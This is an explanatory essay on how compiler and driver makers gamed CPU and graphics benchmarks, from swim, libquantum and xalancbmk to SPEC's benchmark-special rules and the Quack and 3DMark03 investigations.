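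### How Sun's compiler sped up swim

In February 2003 the score of a second program in the same suite, swim, jumped. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2003) for the Sun Fire V1280, a server with twelve 900 MHz processors, lists swim at 56.1 with base settings and 260 with peak settings. Twelve copies of the program took 770 seconds with the base settings and 166 seconds with the peak settings, which included a new one, -Atile:skewp.

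Swim simulates shallow water on a square grid. At each time step, it computes a new value for every grid point from the old values at that point and its neighbours. McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, estimated that Swim does only about three arithmetic operations for each number it reads from or writes to main memory. At that ratio, most computers of the time could do arithmetic about ten times faster than their memory could supply the data, so the processor spent most of its time waiting.

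The cache blocking that worked for matrix300 does not help much here, because swim uses each number only a few times per step. By the next step, newer data have pushed those numbers out of the cache, since the program takes up 191 megabytes and each of the V1280's processors had a cache of 8 megabytes.

McCalpin suspected that Sun's compiler had used time-skewing, which computes many time steps on one part of the grid while that part is in the cache. This is difficult because each step needs values from neighbouring points, which the program may not have loaded yet.

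A single row of cells is enough to show the solution. Suppose the new value of each cell depends on its own old value and those of the cells to its left and right, and the program wants to compute ten time steps. It first loads cells 1 to 100. It can't update cell 100, because that requires cell 101, so in the first step it updates only cells 1 to 99. In the second step it can't update cell 99 either, because it doesn't have the new value of cell 100. The part that it can update shrinks by one cell per step. The program then loads cells 101 to 200 and fills in what it missed:

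| Time step | Cells updated after loading 1–100 | Cells updated after loading 101–200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–99 | 100–199 |
| 2 | 1–98 | 99–198 |
| 3 | 1–97 | 98–197 |
| 10 | 1–90 | 91–190 |

Each block shifts one cell to the left each step, which is the "skew" in the name. The program keeps a few old values at the border between blocks, but otherwise it reads each cell from main memory once for all ten steps instead of ten times. The amount of arithmetic stays about the same.

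McCalpin had no access to Sun's compiler and inferred the method from the size of the gain. He knew of only two families of techniques that could speed up swim substantially, and he could not see how one of them would yield much more than a twofold speedup. Sun's descriptions of its settings, dated three weeks after his post, support his inference. They describe -Atile:skewp as loop tiling (another name for blocking) that "loop skewing" makes possible.

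A later result offers further support. McCalpin had written that time-skewing could remove the memory bottleneck, leaving only the processor to limit swim's speed. In January 2004 Sun tested a V1280 with 1,200 MHz processors, a third faster than before. According to SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2004), swim's base ratio rose only from 56.1 to 57.4, as expected for a program limited by memory. The peak ratio rose from 260 to 314, or 21 percent, though Sun may also have improved its compiler in the meantime.

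### Was the swim optimisation useful to anyone else?

McCalpin accepted the optimisation as valid. He had been thinking about time-skewing since the mid-1990s and had written a technical report on it with the computer scientist David Wonnacott. In one of their experiments, Wonnacott enlarged tomcatv, a program from an earlier SPEC suite, until it outgrew main memory and had to use the disk. Time-skewing then made it run about 30 times as fast.

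McCalpin doubted that Sun's compiler could do the same for a customer's program. Swim spreads its calculation over three subroutines, copies values around the edges of the grid between them, and adds up values from the whole grid in every step. Its main loop uses GOTO jumps, which make it hard for a compiler even to recognise the loop. McCalpin called the work of handling all this "heroic (or masochistic?)". He expected the result to be "very brittle", meaning that a program solving the same equations with slightly different code might gain nothing.

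He also considered swim "really a toy", with a square basin, a square grid and hardly any physics. Another poster, Greg Lindahl, objected that researchers still used shallow-water models for places such as Chesapeake Bay. McCalpin agreed about lakes and coastal waters, but wrote that current models were more likely to use irregular or unstructured grids. He thought it quite unlikely that a compiler could apply time-skewing to those automatically. On an unstructured grid, information about which points are neighbours is available only when the program runs.

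McCalpin worked on IBM's POWER processors, which competed with Sun's, and IBM had adapted its own compiler to swim. In a November 2001 newsgroup post, he explained that the SPEC95 version of swim contained a short loop that ran about once every 800 steps and added up values from the grid, so that the user could check the simulation for errors. For CPU2000, SPEC made the loop run at every step and added a line that kept many compilers from ordering its memory accesses efficiently. Most machines with caches lost at least half their speed on swim.

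McCalpin wrote that he would have fixed the code immediately if it had been a customer's. Because he could not change a benchmark's source code, he had to spend a lot of time getting IBM's compiler team to add an analysis for loops of this form. He said this cost IBM "immensely more money" than fixing the program would have. His account suggests that Sun was not the only company tuning its compiler for swim, and shows how a fixed benchmark leads compiler teams to work on problems that customers don't have.

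McCalpin combined the gains on art and swim to estimate their effect on Sun's score for floating-point throughput, which is the geometric mean of fourteen programs:

(7.1 × 4.6)^(1/14) = 32.7^(1/14) ≈ 1.28

By this calculation, two programs with a total of 1,600 lines had raised the score by 28 percent. McCalpin took the two factors from different machines, and the factor of 7.1 for art includes the effect of the newer processor. With a factor of 2.5 for art, the increase would be 19 percent. This is still close to the 25 percent by which matrix300 could raise the SPEC89 score, even though the later suite had more programs to dilute the effect.

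### Why one Xeon scored 7,860 on libquantum

SPEC's next suite, CPU2006, had twelve integer programs, including libquantum. SPEC's *462.libquantum* (2008) explains that the benchmark uses Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer.

In 2018 the computer scientist Anton Ertl posted results he had collected for several processors to the newsgroup comp.arch. His post, *Apple A12 SPEC CPU2006 results*, lists a ratio of 102 on the libquantum program for Intel's Xeon 8176 and 7,860 for the Xeon Gold 6146, a chip of the same generation. On the other eleven programs, the 6146 had ratios between 32 and 110.

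The hardware site AnandTech got the 102 in its own tests, and the 7,860 came from an official result on SPEC's website. Ertl attributed the difference to compilers. He recommended the AnandTech figures for judging hardware because compiler effects seemed weaker there. He wrote that the official figures made sense for readers who expected Intel's compiler, icc, to speed up their own applications in the same way. He did not name the compiler AnandTech used.

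His table also includes an official result for the Xeon E3-1270, a smaller Intel chip. The geometric means, which follow from his rounded figures, are:

| | Xeon 8176 (AnandTech) | Xeon Gold 6146 (official) | Xeon E3-1270 (official) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libquantum | 102 | 7,860 | 2,400 |
| Geometric mean of the other eleven programs | 38 | 56 | 58 |
| Geometric mean of all twelve | 42 | 84 | 79 |

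Libquantum lifts the 6146's total from 56 to 84. The E3-1270, the only other chip with official results, was slightly faster on the remaining eleven programs combined, but libquantum gives the 6146 the higher total.

The usual explanation has two parts, one of which is the data layout. Chakrabarti and Chow found that libquantum stores a long list of records with two values each, and that its busiest loops use only one of the values. Separating them made the program 51 to 82 percent faster on their five systems. When they ran four copies at once on one of these systems, the gain rose from 51 percent to 123 percent, because the copies shared a cache and a connection to memory.

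The other part is automatic parallelisation, in which the compiler divides a loop among several processor cores. The test timed a single copy of each program, so most of the cores were idle unless the compiler did this. Libquantum is easy to parallelise because a loop can update each record without waiting for the others. Ertl's table fits this explanation. The twelve-core 6146 ran libquantum 3.3 times as fast as the four-core E3-1270, but the two were within about 15 percent of each other on each of the other eleven programs.

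These two techniques probably don't account for the whole 77-fold difference between 102 and 7,860. Twelve cores can make a program at most about twelve times faster, and an 82 percent gain from the new layout would raise this to 22. A server with two such chips could reach 44. Intel's compiler may also have used SIMD instructions, or combined several loops so that the data stayed in the cache between them.

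By the s^(1/n) rule, a factor of 77 on one of twelve programs raises the overall score by 44 percent. This is more than matrix300 ever contributed, even though libquantum was a working research tool and the suite was larger. Part of the reason is that processors had gained cores, so a program that a compiler could split among them could pull further ahead of programs it could not split.

Compilers also affected the rest of the suite. Without libquantum, the 6146 still scored 46 percent higher than AnandTech's 8176, though its top clock speed was only 11 percent higher. The biggest difference was on hmmer, a program that searches protein sequences, where the 6146 had a ratio of 110 and the 8176 had 35. SPEC (2017) also published an official score of 82.7 for a Lenovo server with the 8176, about twice the total calculated from AnandTech's figures. The comparison is rough, because Lenovo's score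 was a peak score and its server had four of the chips. But a buyer relying only on the official score would have expected far more from the 8176 than AnandTech measured.

### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

SPEC left libquantum out of CPU2017 but kept a version of xalancbmk, a program compiler writers had known since 2006. Xalancbmk converts XML documents into other formats, such as web pages. Unlike art and swim, it was a large C++ program and did not depend on a few loops over long lists of numbers.

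In February 2024 SPEC added a note to CPU2017 results, well over 2,000 of them according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). SPEC had ruled that the compiler used improved xalancbmk's performance through "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", which it applied in a transformation with narrow applicability. SPEC would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but left the existing ones in its database for historical reference.

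ServeTheHome checked about 100 of the results and found the note on those that used older versions of Intel's compiler, such as 2022.1, but not on those that used version 2023.2.3. Most of the affected results were for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, because results for the fifth generation mostly used the newer compiler.

SPEC's wording makes this a more serious case than art or swim. Sun's optimisations worked on a particular kind of data or calculation, so other programs could in principle have gained from them. According to SPEC, Intel's relied on knowing the benchmark's code and its input. SPEC has kept the input data in separate files since SPEC92, but it distributes those files with the suite, so compiler writers can study them and choose transformations to suit them.

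The note gives no figure for the speed-up. ServeTheHome expected only a small effect on the overall scores, since xalancbmk is one of ten integer programs. If the optimisation made xalancbmk 1.5 times as fast, the overall score would rise by 4 percent, and if it doubled the speed, by 7 percent. Either increase would be much smaller than the effect of libquantum, but about as large as the improvement in LLVM's integer scores on SPEC CPU 2026 from two years of general compiler development.

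## When does optimising for a benchmark become cheating?

On 8 January 1996, three days after Intel admitted that a compiler bug had inflated its scores, John Mashey posted a list to the newsgroup comp.arch. Mashey sorted the ways of raising a benchmark score into seven steps, from sensible through dubious to dishonest:

| Step | What people do | Mashey's comment or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile the benchmark with a simple, standard setting | Many people work this way |
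| 2 | Analyse the program closely and choose settings to suit it | Some customers with heavy computing work do the same |
| 3 | Use the benchmark to find and fix weaknesses in the compiler | Everybody does this, and it is good |
| 4 | Add new compiler settings | Acceptable if the settings have a general use |
| 5 | Add optimisations aimed precisely at the benchmark that do little elsewhere | The eqntott optimisation |
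| 6 | Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself | A search for the word "DONGARRA" |
| 7 | Target the benchmark so narrowly that the compiler produces wrong code, which the benchmark happens not to expose | A Dhrystone trick on an early Motorola processor |

Any customer can take steps 1 and 2, but the others require control of the compiler. Mashey did not object to compiler writers studying benchmarks, and he suspected SPEC had encouraged better compilers. His objections began at step 5. He thought a little of this was hard to stop, but that scores would stop reflecting performance on real programs if large teams spent their time tuning for a few lines of code.

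### Tricks with Dhrystone and Linpack

Mashey took his worst examples from two older benchmarks, Dhrystone and Linpack. Dhrystone is a short program that Reinhold Weicker wrote in 1984 to imitate the typical mix of operations in systems software. Linpack, by Jack Dongarra, measures how fast a computer solves a system of linear equations.

Dhrystone spends much of its time copying a string of 30 characters. A program normally copies a string piece by piece until it finds the marker at the end. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor instead padded the string to 32 bytes and placed it at a convenient memory address. The program could then copy the whole string with four instructions, two 16-byte loads and two 16-byte stores. Dhrystone scores were 30 to 40 percent higher than expected.

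The copy was correct, and Mashey did not consider the trick illegal. But the trick worked only if the compiler could see the string in the program text, and in most programs it can't. Mashey had also never seen a real program that spent 40 percent of its time copying strings, or one whose strings were all the same length. He put it at step 5.

At step 6 he put a Fortran compiler that searched its input for the word "DONGARRA". If it found the name, it treated the program as Linpack and produced perfect code for it. The result was again correct, but no other program would trigger the optimisation.

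The step 7 example dates from the days of the Motorola 68010, an early-1980s processor. A compiler produced fast string-copying code that relied on the string starting at a suitable address, as Dhrystone's did. If someone changed Dhrystone slightly so that the string started elsewhere, which the language allows, the compiler produced the same code and the program crashed.

In December 1996, Mashey revised his judgement of some of these tricks. He now called the search for "DONGARRA" "clearly unethical", but special code that breaks in other programs only "probably wrong". The change makes sense, because a compiler writer can produce faulty code by accident, as Intel apparently did with eqntott, but has to decide to make a compiler search for a benchmark author's name.

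Mashey did not consider a benchmark's collapse a sign of cheating in itself. An early version of Dhrystone lost much of its value when compilers began removing dead code across larger parts of a program, and matrix300 collapsed when compilers began using cache blocking. In both cases, he wrote, compilers had improved fundamentally and the benchmark happened to be affected.

### How general is general enough?

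Cliff Click, the Motorola compiler researcher, objected to placing eqntott at step 5 because he regarded the optimisation as a special case of a useful technique. Mashey replied on 11 January that he didn't think they disagreed, since both disliked compilers that recognised eqntott and little else. Click was defending the idea, while Mashey was judging companies' implementations of it, including the checks that decided when to apply it, which could be narrow even if the idea was general. Mashey admitted that the line between steps 5 and 6 was fuzzy.

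McCalpin raised the problem again in 2003, while trying to work out how Sun's compiler had sped up swim, a water simulation. A programmer can write the same equations in one subroutine or three, with an explicit loop or with GOTO jumps, and can update the edges of the grid at different points. McCalpin compared the possibilities to a binary tree with several levels. Five independent either-or choices give 32 versions of the program. He accepted that a company's optimisation might not have to work on all of them to be called general, but asked "how many is enough to avoid the label 'benchmark special'?"

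### How database companies came to ban benchmark specials

Database companies had faced the same question ten years earlier. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body founded in 1988, publishes benchmarks for database systems. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, measured how many simple bank transactions a system could complete per second.

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results. The option bypassed many of the features that protect data integrity. Standish said the remaining features were just enough to run TPC-A, according to the trade news site Tech Monitor. Oracle answered that it had followed the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, the TPC's own history, concedes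 that Oracle had some justification.

Hal Berenson, who worked on a competing database at Digital, was one of the angriest critics. In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), he recalled that Digital's engineers could not think of any real application that could use the option, so the company pushed hard for a ban. He admitted that TPC benchmarks had inspired features in every database, including Digital's, and that some were fairly narrow. But Digital would add a feature only if some class of real applications could use it.

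Berenson also saw that a ban would be hard to enforce. In a July 1993 newsgroup thread, *Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, he asked how a company could prove that a feature was not a benchmark special. If it had to produce a customer who used the feature, would one be enough, or two, or ten? An earlier post in the thread concluded that benchmark specials were "in the eye of the beholder".

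The council passed its ban, Clause 0.2, in September 1993. It prohibits anything whose "primary purpose" is to improve TPC results without a corresponding use in real applications. The clause took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test discrete transactions against it. Shanley notes that the council never formally decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special, so the case that had prompted the ban didn't clarify what it covered. Violations are also hard to establish, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company's primary purpose was.

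### Weicker's two criteria

SPEC's 1995 rules prohibited software "designed specifically" for its benchmarks, but did not make clear how to identify it. Weicker warned that neither an unusually high SPECratio on one program nor machine code that looks handwritten proves a violation. Both can hint at a problem, but they can also result from optimisations that SPEC encourages. He proposed two other criteria.

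The first is whether the compiler produces correct code for all programs, not just for the benchmark. An optimisation aimed too closely at one program may also alter others incorrectly. SPEC makes the same point in its overview of the 2026 suites, quoting an anonymous joke that any program can run as fast as you like if its answers don't have to be correct.

Weicker's other criterion is whether the compiler speeds up similar programs in a similar way. He objected to compilers that recognise only the benchmark and fetch prepared code for it, but not to pattern matching in general, since every optimiser recognises common pieces of code and replaces them with faster ones. An engineer can check for this by writing a near-copy test, a program almost identical to the benchmark, and examining what the compiler does with it, which Weicker called "still more of an art".

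These criteria did not settle who should apply them. SPEC's members disagreed about whether the organisation should rule on individual optimisations at all.

### What SPEC's rules say now

SPEC now rules on benchmark specials. In rule 1.4.2 of the CPU 2026 run rules, it defines a benchmark special as a performance method tuned so narrowly or artificially to one of its benchmarks that real programs by other authors could not reasonably gain from it. The definition also covers "magic numbers", such as a built-in limit that a compiler writer chose because it suits one benchmark.

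SPEC treats the checks a compiler makes before applying an optimisation as part of the method itself. This resolves the confusion between Click and Mashey, because the committee has to judge what a company built rather than the idea behind it.

Two tests come first, and SPEC calls both of them objective. Under Test A, a method is a benchmark special if someone demonstrates any of the following:

- The compiler detects the benchmark from SPEC-specific information, such as a name or a file path.
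- The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, its input or output files, or the compiler's own internal version of the program.
- The method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

The search for "DONGARRA" would fail on the first point if Linpack were a SPEC program.

Under Test B, a method is not a benchmark special if it makes at least one independent piece of real-world code more than 1.75 percent faster. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten runs with it off. Code that takes 100 seconds without the method would have to finish in less than about 98.3 seconds with it. The code must come from widely used, production-quality software, but the tester may measure only part of the program, using data the program itself would produce.

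The two tests combine as follows:

| | Test B demonstrated | Test B not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Test A demonstrated | Consider C and D | Benchmark special |
| Test A not demonstrated | Not a benchmark special | Consider C and D |

C and D are lists of indicators that SPEC calls subjective. The C indicators count against a method if its preconditions are so specific that a real program would not reasonably meet them, or if the method would not reasonably work in a real program or speed it up.

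The D indicators count in a method's favour. They include working across a common class of programs, as loop unrolling does, and helping significantly different pieces of code, even if these are other SPEC programs. A gain of more than 1.75 percent on a specially written demonstration program also counts, though less than a gain on a real program. SPEC considers, too, whether any magic numbers suit at least one real program and whether a "community" compiler has accepted the method.

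SPEC's answer to Berenson and McCalpin is thus that one real program is enough, provided that nobody demonstrates Test A. This standard is generous because, although it excludes optimisations that are useless elsewhere, it does not require the gains elsewhere to be close to the gain on the benchmark. A method that makes a benchmark ten times as fast and one other program 2 percent faster passes Test B, even though the benchmark score is then a very poor guide to the gain on other software.

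A separate rule, 1.4.1, keeps Weicker's first criterion by requiring correct code for a class of programs larger than the SPEC benchmarks. It also requires the methods to be documented, supported and generally available. This addresses another of Mashey's concerns in 1996, that companies might test with compilers that hardly any customer used.

### What testers may still do

SPEC still allows much deliberate tuning. Testers may run as many experiments as they like to find the best compiler settings, a practice SPEC calls "flag mining". This is an extreme form of Mashey's step 2. But they may not use settings that contain the names of a benchmark's source files, variables or subroutines.

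Testers may also use feedback-directed optimisation for a peak score, but SPEC prohibits it for base scores. The compiler builds a trial version of the program, measures how it runs on a separate training input, and uses the measurements to build the final version. Only measurements could justify tricks like the rearranged "if" tests in eqntott. A compiler that takes such measurements itself may use them for a peak score. But if its developers measured the benchmark in advance and built the answer into the compiler, they would risk failing Test A.

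SPEC allows compilers to divide a program automatically among several processor cores for the SPECspeed suites, but not for SPECrate. Mashey had explained in January 1996 why dividing work this way can mislead buyers even when the compiler does nothing improper. Suppose a two-processor machine has a floating-point score of 20. Each processor might score 20 alone and gain nothing from sharing the work, or each might score 11 alone and share the work very well. The first machine is nearly twice as good for a customer with many separate jobs to run, but both machines have the same score.

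### Applying the rule to four earlier cases

SPEC has not judged matrix300, eqntott or swim under the 2026 rule, and its decision on xalancbmk came two years before the rule. The verdicts below are therefore unofficial and based on published evidence. SPEC's committee can demand source code and might decide differently.

| Program and method | Test A | Test B | Unofficial verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
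| matrix300, cache blocking | No evidence | Very likely passes | Not a benchmark special |
| eqntott, Intel's wide loads | Probably met | Not demonstrated | Probably a benchmark special |
| swim, Sun's time-skewing | No evidence | Unknown | Open, depends on C and D |
| xalancbmk, Intel's transformation | Met, going by SPEC's findings | Not demonstrated | Benchmark special |

Matrix300 is the easiest case because cache blocking works on any program that multiplies large matrices in the usual way, so a tester should easily find real code that gains more than 1.75 percent. Cache blocking also sped up nasa7, another program in the same suite.

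Whether the eqntott optimisation was cheating depends on how it was implemented. Intel's compiler searched for particular sequences in eqntott, and it would meet Test A if it stored a copy of them. A compiler that applied wide loads to any suitable loop would probably pass Test B, for example on image-processing software. Intel's first version would have broken the rules either way, because it produced incorrect code.

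Swim is the hardest case to judge. Sun described the compiler setting publicly, and nothing suggests that the compiler identified swim by name or contained a copy of it. McCalpin expected the optimisation to fail on slightly different code but could not check. His colleague Wonnacott's thirtyfold gain on tomcatv does not count for Test B, because tomcatv is a SPEC program and the experiment did not involve Sun's compiler, but it does support the D indicator that the technique can help other code. However, the special handling swim needs suggests that the optimisation has preconditions few real programs would meet. Test B would have settled the matter in Sun's favour if its compiler had sped up a single independent ocean model by 2 percent.

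SPEC found that the compiler relied on prior knowledge of xalancbmk's code and data, which closely matches the third point of Test A. SPEC also found that the transformation had narrow applicability, so it is unlikely to pass Test B.

Whether an optimisation is acceptable does not depend on the size of the gain. Blocking is acceptable even though it made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, whereas Intel's work on xalancbmk is unacceptable even though it probably added only a few percent to the overall score.

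### Why sealcrypto became so much faster

The most recent suspicious-looking jump is in sealcrypto, the encrypted-search program in SPEC CPU 2026, which ran 63 to 129 percent faster with LLVM 22 than with LLVM 20. ServeTheHome could not say why, but about two weeks later jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) offered an explanation.

Encryption software constantly multiplies 64-bit numbers, and each product can be up to 128 bits long. Sealcrypto calculates these products in pieces, much as people multiply on paper. To multiply 47 by 86, one can add 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6. Sealcrypto splits each number into a high half and a low half of 32 bits:

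x × y = (x_high × y_high) × 2⁶⁴ + (x_high × y_low + x_low × y_high) × 2³² + x_low × y_low

This takes four multiplications, plus several additions and shifts to combine the results. But Intel and AMD processors have a single instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns the full product. The GCC 14 compiler translates all the steps as written, while LLVM 22 recognises what they calculate and uses the single instruction. On the same Intel processor, the program took 108 seconds and 3,113 billion instructions with GCC, and 50.5 seconds and 1,214 billion instructions with LLVM.

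An LLVM developer submitted the patch behind this change in November 2025, after the release of the older version that ServeTheHome tested. The patch therefore probably explains much of ServeTheHome's result too, although jia.je compared LLVM 22 with GCC, not with LLVM 20.

The patch is a pattern matcher, like Intel's code for eqntott, but much broader. *Match long high-half multiply* (Green, 2025) covers four common ways of writing the calculation, which differ in how they handle carried digits. The patch also includes thousands of lines of tests. Some apply Weicker's first criterion by checking that the compiler leaves alone similar-looking calculations that would give a different answer. A reviewer, dtcxzyw (2025), pointed out another variant in xxHash, a program for computing checksums. Independent software evidently does contain this kind of code, though McCalpin's question of how many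 variants are enough also applies here.

Under rule 1.4.2, nothing in the patch points to Test A. Its description does not mention SPEC, and the patterns follow from the arithmetic. A gain of more than 1.75 percent on one independent program would satisfy Test B. Even without that measurement, the D indicators favour the patch, because it also speeds up a multiplication in the chess engine Stockfish, another program in the suite, and because LLVM, presumably a community compiler in SPEC's sense, has adopted it.

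So the jump in sealcrypto looks legitimate, but we can learn little from it about the software the benchmark is based on. Microsoft's SEAL encryption library already uses 128-bit arithmetic directly if the compiler supports it, and GCC does. SPEC removed this shortcut because it wanted the same portable code for every compiler. According to jia.je, the patch essentially restores what SPEC had taken out. Customers who run the original library, built with a suitable compiler, already had the fast multiplication.

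## How was the gaming detected?

ServeTheHome noticed sealcrypto because it had sped up far more than most of the other programs, and jia.je then found the likely reason in the compiler's output. Many investigations of suspicious scores have followed the same pattern. Someone notices an odd published score, then someone reads the compiled code or changes the test slightly to see whether the speedup remains. An odd score is weak evidence by itself, but it is much harder to explain innocently if the speedup disappears when the tester changes only the program's name.

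### Scores that stand out

The cheapest method is to look through the published results for one program whose SPECratio is far above the rest. Three of the best-known cases are easy to spot this way:

| Machine | Program | Its SPECratio | Highest ratio among the other programs | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Powerstation 550 | matrix300 | 730 | about 140 | 5 |
| Sun Blade 1000 | art | 8,176 | 1,775 | 5 |
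| Intel Xeon Gold 6146 | libquantum | 7,860 | 110 | 71 |

These figures are consistent with Weicker's warning that a high ratio is a hint and not a proof. Matrix300 and art stand out by about the same factor, although cache blocking is useful to many more programs than a new data layout. A buyer can infer from a large outlier that the overall score is a poor guide to other programs, but not how many of them the optimisation would help.

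The method also misses small gains. The other eleven programs on the Xeon Gold 6146 had ratios between 32 and 110, because some programs suit a processor better than others. If a compiler trick had raised one of them from 50 to 75, that result alone would not have looked unusual.

An outlying score can also come from an error in the benchmark. Some of Intel's phone processors did surprisingly badly on Geekbench 2, Primate Labs' processor benchmark. In *AnTuTu and Intel*, a July 2013 thread on AnandTech's forum, a Primate Labs developer explained that two of the image-processing tests contained a programming error. They read memory that the program had never filled, which could contain extremely small numbers that slow a processor down massively. Primate Labs left the error in because fixing it would have made new Geekbench 2 scores incomparable with old ones, and planned to release Geekbench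 3 the following month.

### Near-copies of eqntott

Near-copy tests come closer to an answer. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a company that tested compilers, published the best-known set in 1995 and early 1996. Eqntott's comparison function goes through two rows of numbers and returns 1, 0 or −1, and each test program contained a version of it with some detail changed.

In one test, Glaeser changed only the function's return values, from 1, 0 and −1 to 2, 0 and −1. This should barely affect speed, because the function returns just once, at the end. Some compilers still produced slow code for the altered version. They must have checked for the original return values before using their fast code, and it is hard to see why a general method for speeding up loops would need to do that.

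Other changes exposed a worse problem. When Glaeser altered the loop bounds or the data types, some compilers produced code that gave wrong answers. The data types make a good example. The original function changes every 2 to a 0 before it compares two numbers. The near-copy changes every 2 to −1 instead, and stores one number in a signed 16-bit variable and the other in an unsigned one:

| | Signed variable x | Unsigned variable y | Are they equal? |
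|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetched from memory | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| After replacement in the original | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| After replacement in the near-copy | −1 | 65,535 | No |

An unsigned variable can't hold a negative number, so the sixteen bits that represent −1 in a signed variable represent 65,535 in an unsigned one. The function should now treat x as smaller and return −1. The early equality test that some compilers had added to eqntott is safe in the original, but in the near-copy it skips a pair that differs, so the function may return 0.

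Glaeser (1996), in *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*, announced two further tests. The first gives the function a wider range of values than eqntott uses, to catch compilers that assume the narrow range. The second places the rows of numbers at different memory addresses. A row of 16-bit numbers can start at any even address, but some processors can load 64 bits at once only from an address divisible by 8. If the compiler uses these wide loads without ensuring that the address is divisible by 8, the program fails. The early Dhrystone trick on the Motorola 68010 had the same flaw.

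If the compiled code gives a wrong answer, the compiler breaks SPEC's rules, which require correct code whatever the compiler writer intended. Slow code is less conclusive, because it shows only that the optimisation does not cover one of the many possible variants. Passing the tests doesn't prove much either, because Glaeser put the source code on a public server, and a compiler team could extend its pattern to cover only these programs.

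### Reading the compiled code

An engineer can also read the instructions a compiler produces for the benchmark. The AnandTech thread was mostly about such a case, involving the popular phone benchmark AnTuTu. AnTuTu contained code from an old test called nbench, and one loop in that code set or cleared long runs of bits. Intel's compiler replaced this loop with code that filled memory in larger pieces.

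A forum member called Exophase argued that Intel had aimed this at the benchmark. The replacement makes a program faster only when the runs of bits are long, and slower when they are short. The runs are long in nbench, but the compiler could not have determined that from the source code. Intel had also added the replacement to its compiler only recently, shortly before a new version of AnTuTu. Another member answered that compilers exist to find the most efficient code for each processor, and a third pointed out that GCC does something similar to one part of Stream, a memory benchmark.

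Exophase makes a good point about the length of the runs, because knowledge of it could hardly have come from anywhere but the benchmark. But this is still an inference from one program. A near-copy with short runs would have tested it directly.

Reading the code is more useful for explaining a gain than for judging whether it was legitimate. It helped Motorola find the error behind Intel's eqntott score, while for sealcrypto it suggested that no gaming had occurred.

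### Comparing results before and after a change

When a company removes an optimisation, the next round of results can show what effect it had. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers, each with two 60-core Xeon processors. One used the older Platinum 8490H and a compiler that still had the xalancbmk optimisation, while the other used the newer Platinum 8580 and a compiler without it.

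The two processors have nearly identical cores, but the 8580 has a base clock 100 MHz higher and a top clock 500 MHz higher, so it should be faster on every test. It was faster on nine of the ten integer tests but clearly slower on the tenth, xalancbmk.

This is strong evidence that the compiler caused the older machine's lead on that program. It is much weaker evidence of the effect's size, because the servers also came from different makers and the processors differed in memory speed and internal layout. ServeTheHome estimated that the optimisation had raised the overall score by a single-digit percentage, which could mean that xalancbmk ran anywhere from about 10 percent faster to more than twice as fast. Running both compilers on the same server would have narrowed that range.

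Nor does the comparison reveal why Intel removed the code. One reader speculated that it might have caused a security problem.

### ATI and Quake III

Makers of graphics cards and phones can get the same effect without changing a compiler, because they control software that runs alongside the benchmark and can check for its name. Testers can detect this by renaming the benchmark and running it again. Both versions do the same work on the same hardware, so any repeatable difference in speed must come from the software recognizing the name.

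In October 2001 the hardware site HardOCP changed "Quake" to "Quack" in the program for Quake III Arena, a game reviewers relied on heavily to compare graphics cards. On ATI's new Radeon 8500, Quack ran about 15 percent slower than Quake, according to Slashdot (2001), but it also looked better. ATI's driver, the software that passes a game's drawing commands to the card, had been checking for Quake III and reducing the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces in the game. Lower-quality textures take up less memory and move through the machine faster.

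The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI. It said that many players themselves traded image quality for speed in the game's settings, and that the difference was obvious only in a picture enlarged to four times its size. It also argued that a graphics card and its driver are a single product, and that anyone who judged a card by one game had only themselves to blame.

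Unlike SPEC programs, Quake III was a game people wanted to play, so its players benefited from the extra speed. But ATI told nobody about the change until others found it. Reviewers who compared the Radeon's frame rate with a rival's didn't know that the cards were drawing different pictures, and readers used those numbers to predict how the Radeon would run other games.

Three weeks later ATI had new drivers. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the picture quality now matched that of Nvidia's GeForce3 and that the two cards' speeds were within 4 percent of each other. ATI also told him that its other Quake III optimisations now worked in every game built on the same engine.

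### Nvidia and 3DMark03

The most thorough investigation of this kind concerned 3DMark03, a graphics benchmark from the Finnish company Futuremark. The benchmark draws four game-like scenes while the camera moves along a fixed path, so anyone who knows the path also knows which parts of a scene will never appear on the screen.

Futuremark had already suspended results from three Nvidia drivers that were officially "optimized for 3DMark03", TechSpot's *Futuremark disabling certain NVIDIA driver results* reported. On 14 May 2003 Nvidia released driver 44.03, and its download page, *Win9x* (2003), promised "an incredible 30% increase in performance". The magazine ExtremeTech noticed that its 3DMark03 scores did not match its results from eight real games. It at first attributed the mismatch to differences between the programs, according to the extract in Neowin's *Nvidia caught cheating again*.

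A special version of the benchmark, which Futuremark supplied to paying members of its test programme, exposed the driver's gaming. This version lets the user steer the camera freely. When the camera left its usual path, the sky in one scene ended abruptly, and in another the stars smeared across the picture.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), published on 23 May, identified eight ways in which the driver detected parts of the benchmark. Once it had found them, it saved work by several methods:

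- It cut off the sky just outside the camera's normal view, so that the card had less to draw.
- It ignored commands to wipe the previous picture from memory, except in the places where the camera would have shown the smears.
- It replaced some of the benchmark's shaders, the small programs that calculate colours and positions, with cheaper ones. The new water looked similar but not identical, and on some systems the early part of that scene ran more than twice as fast.

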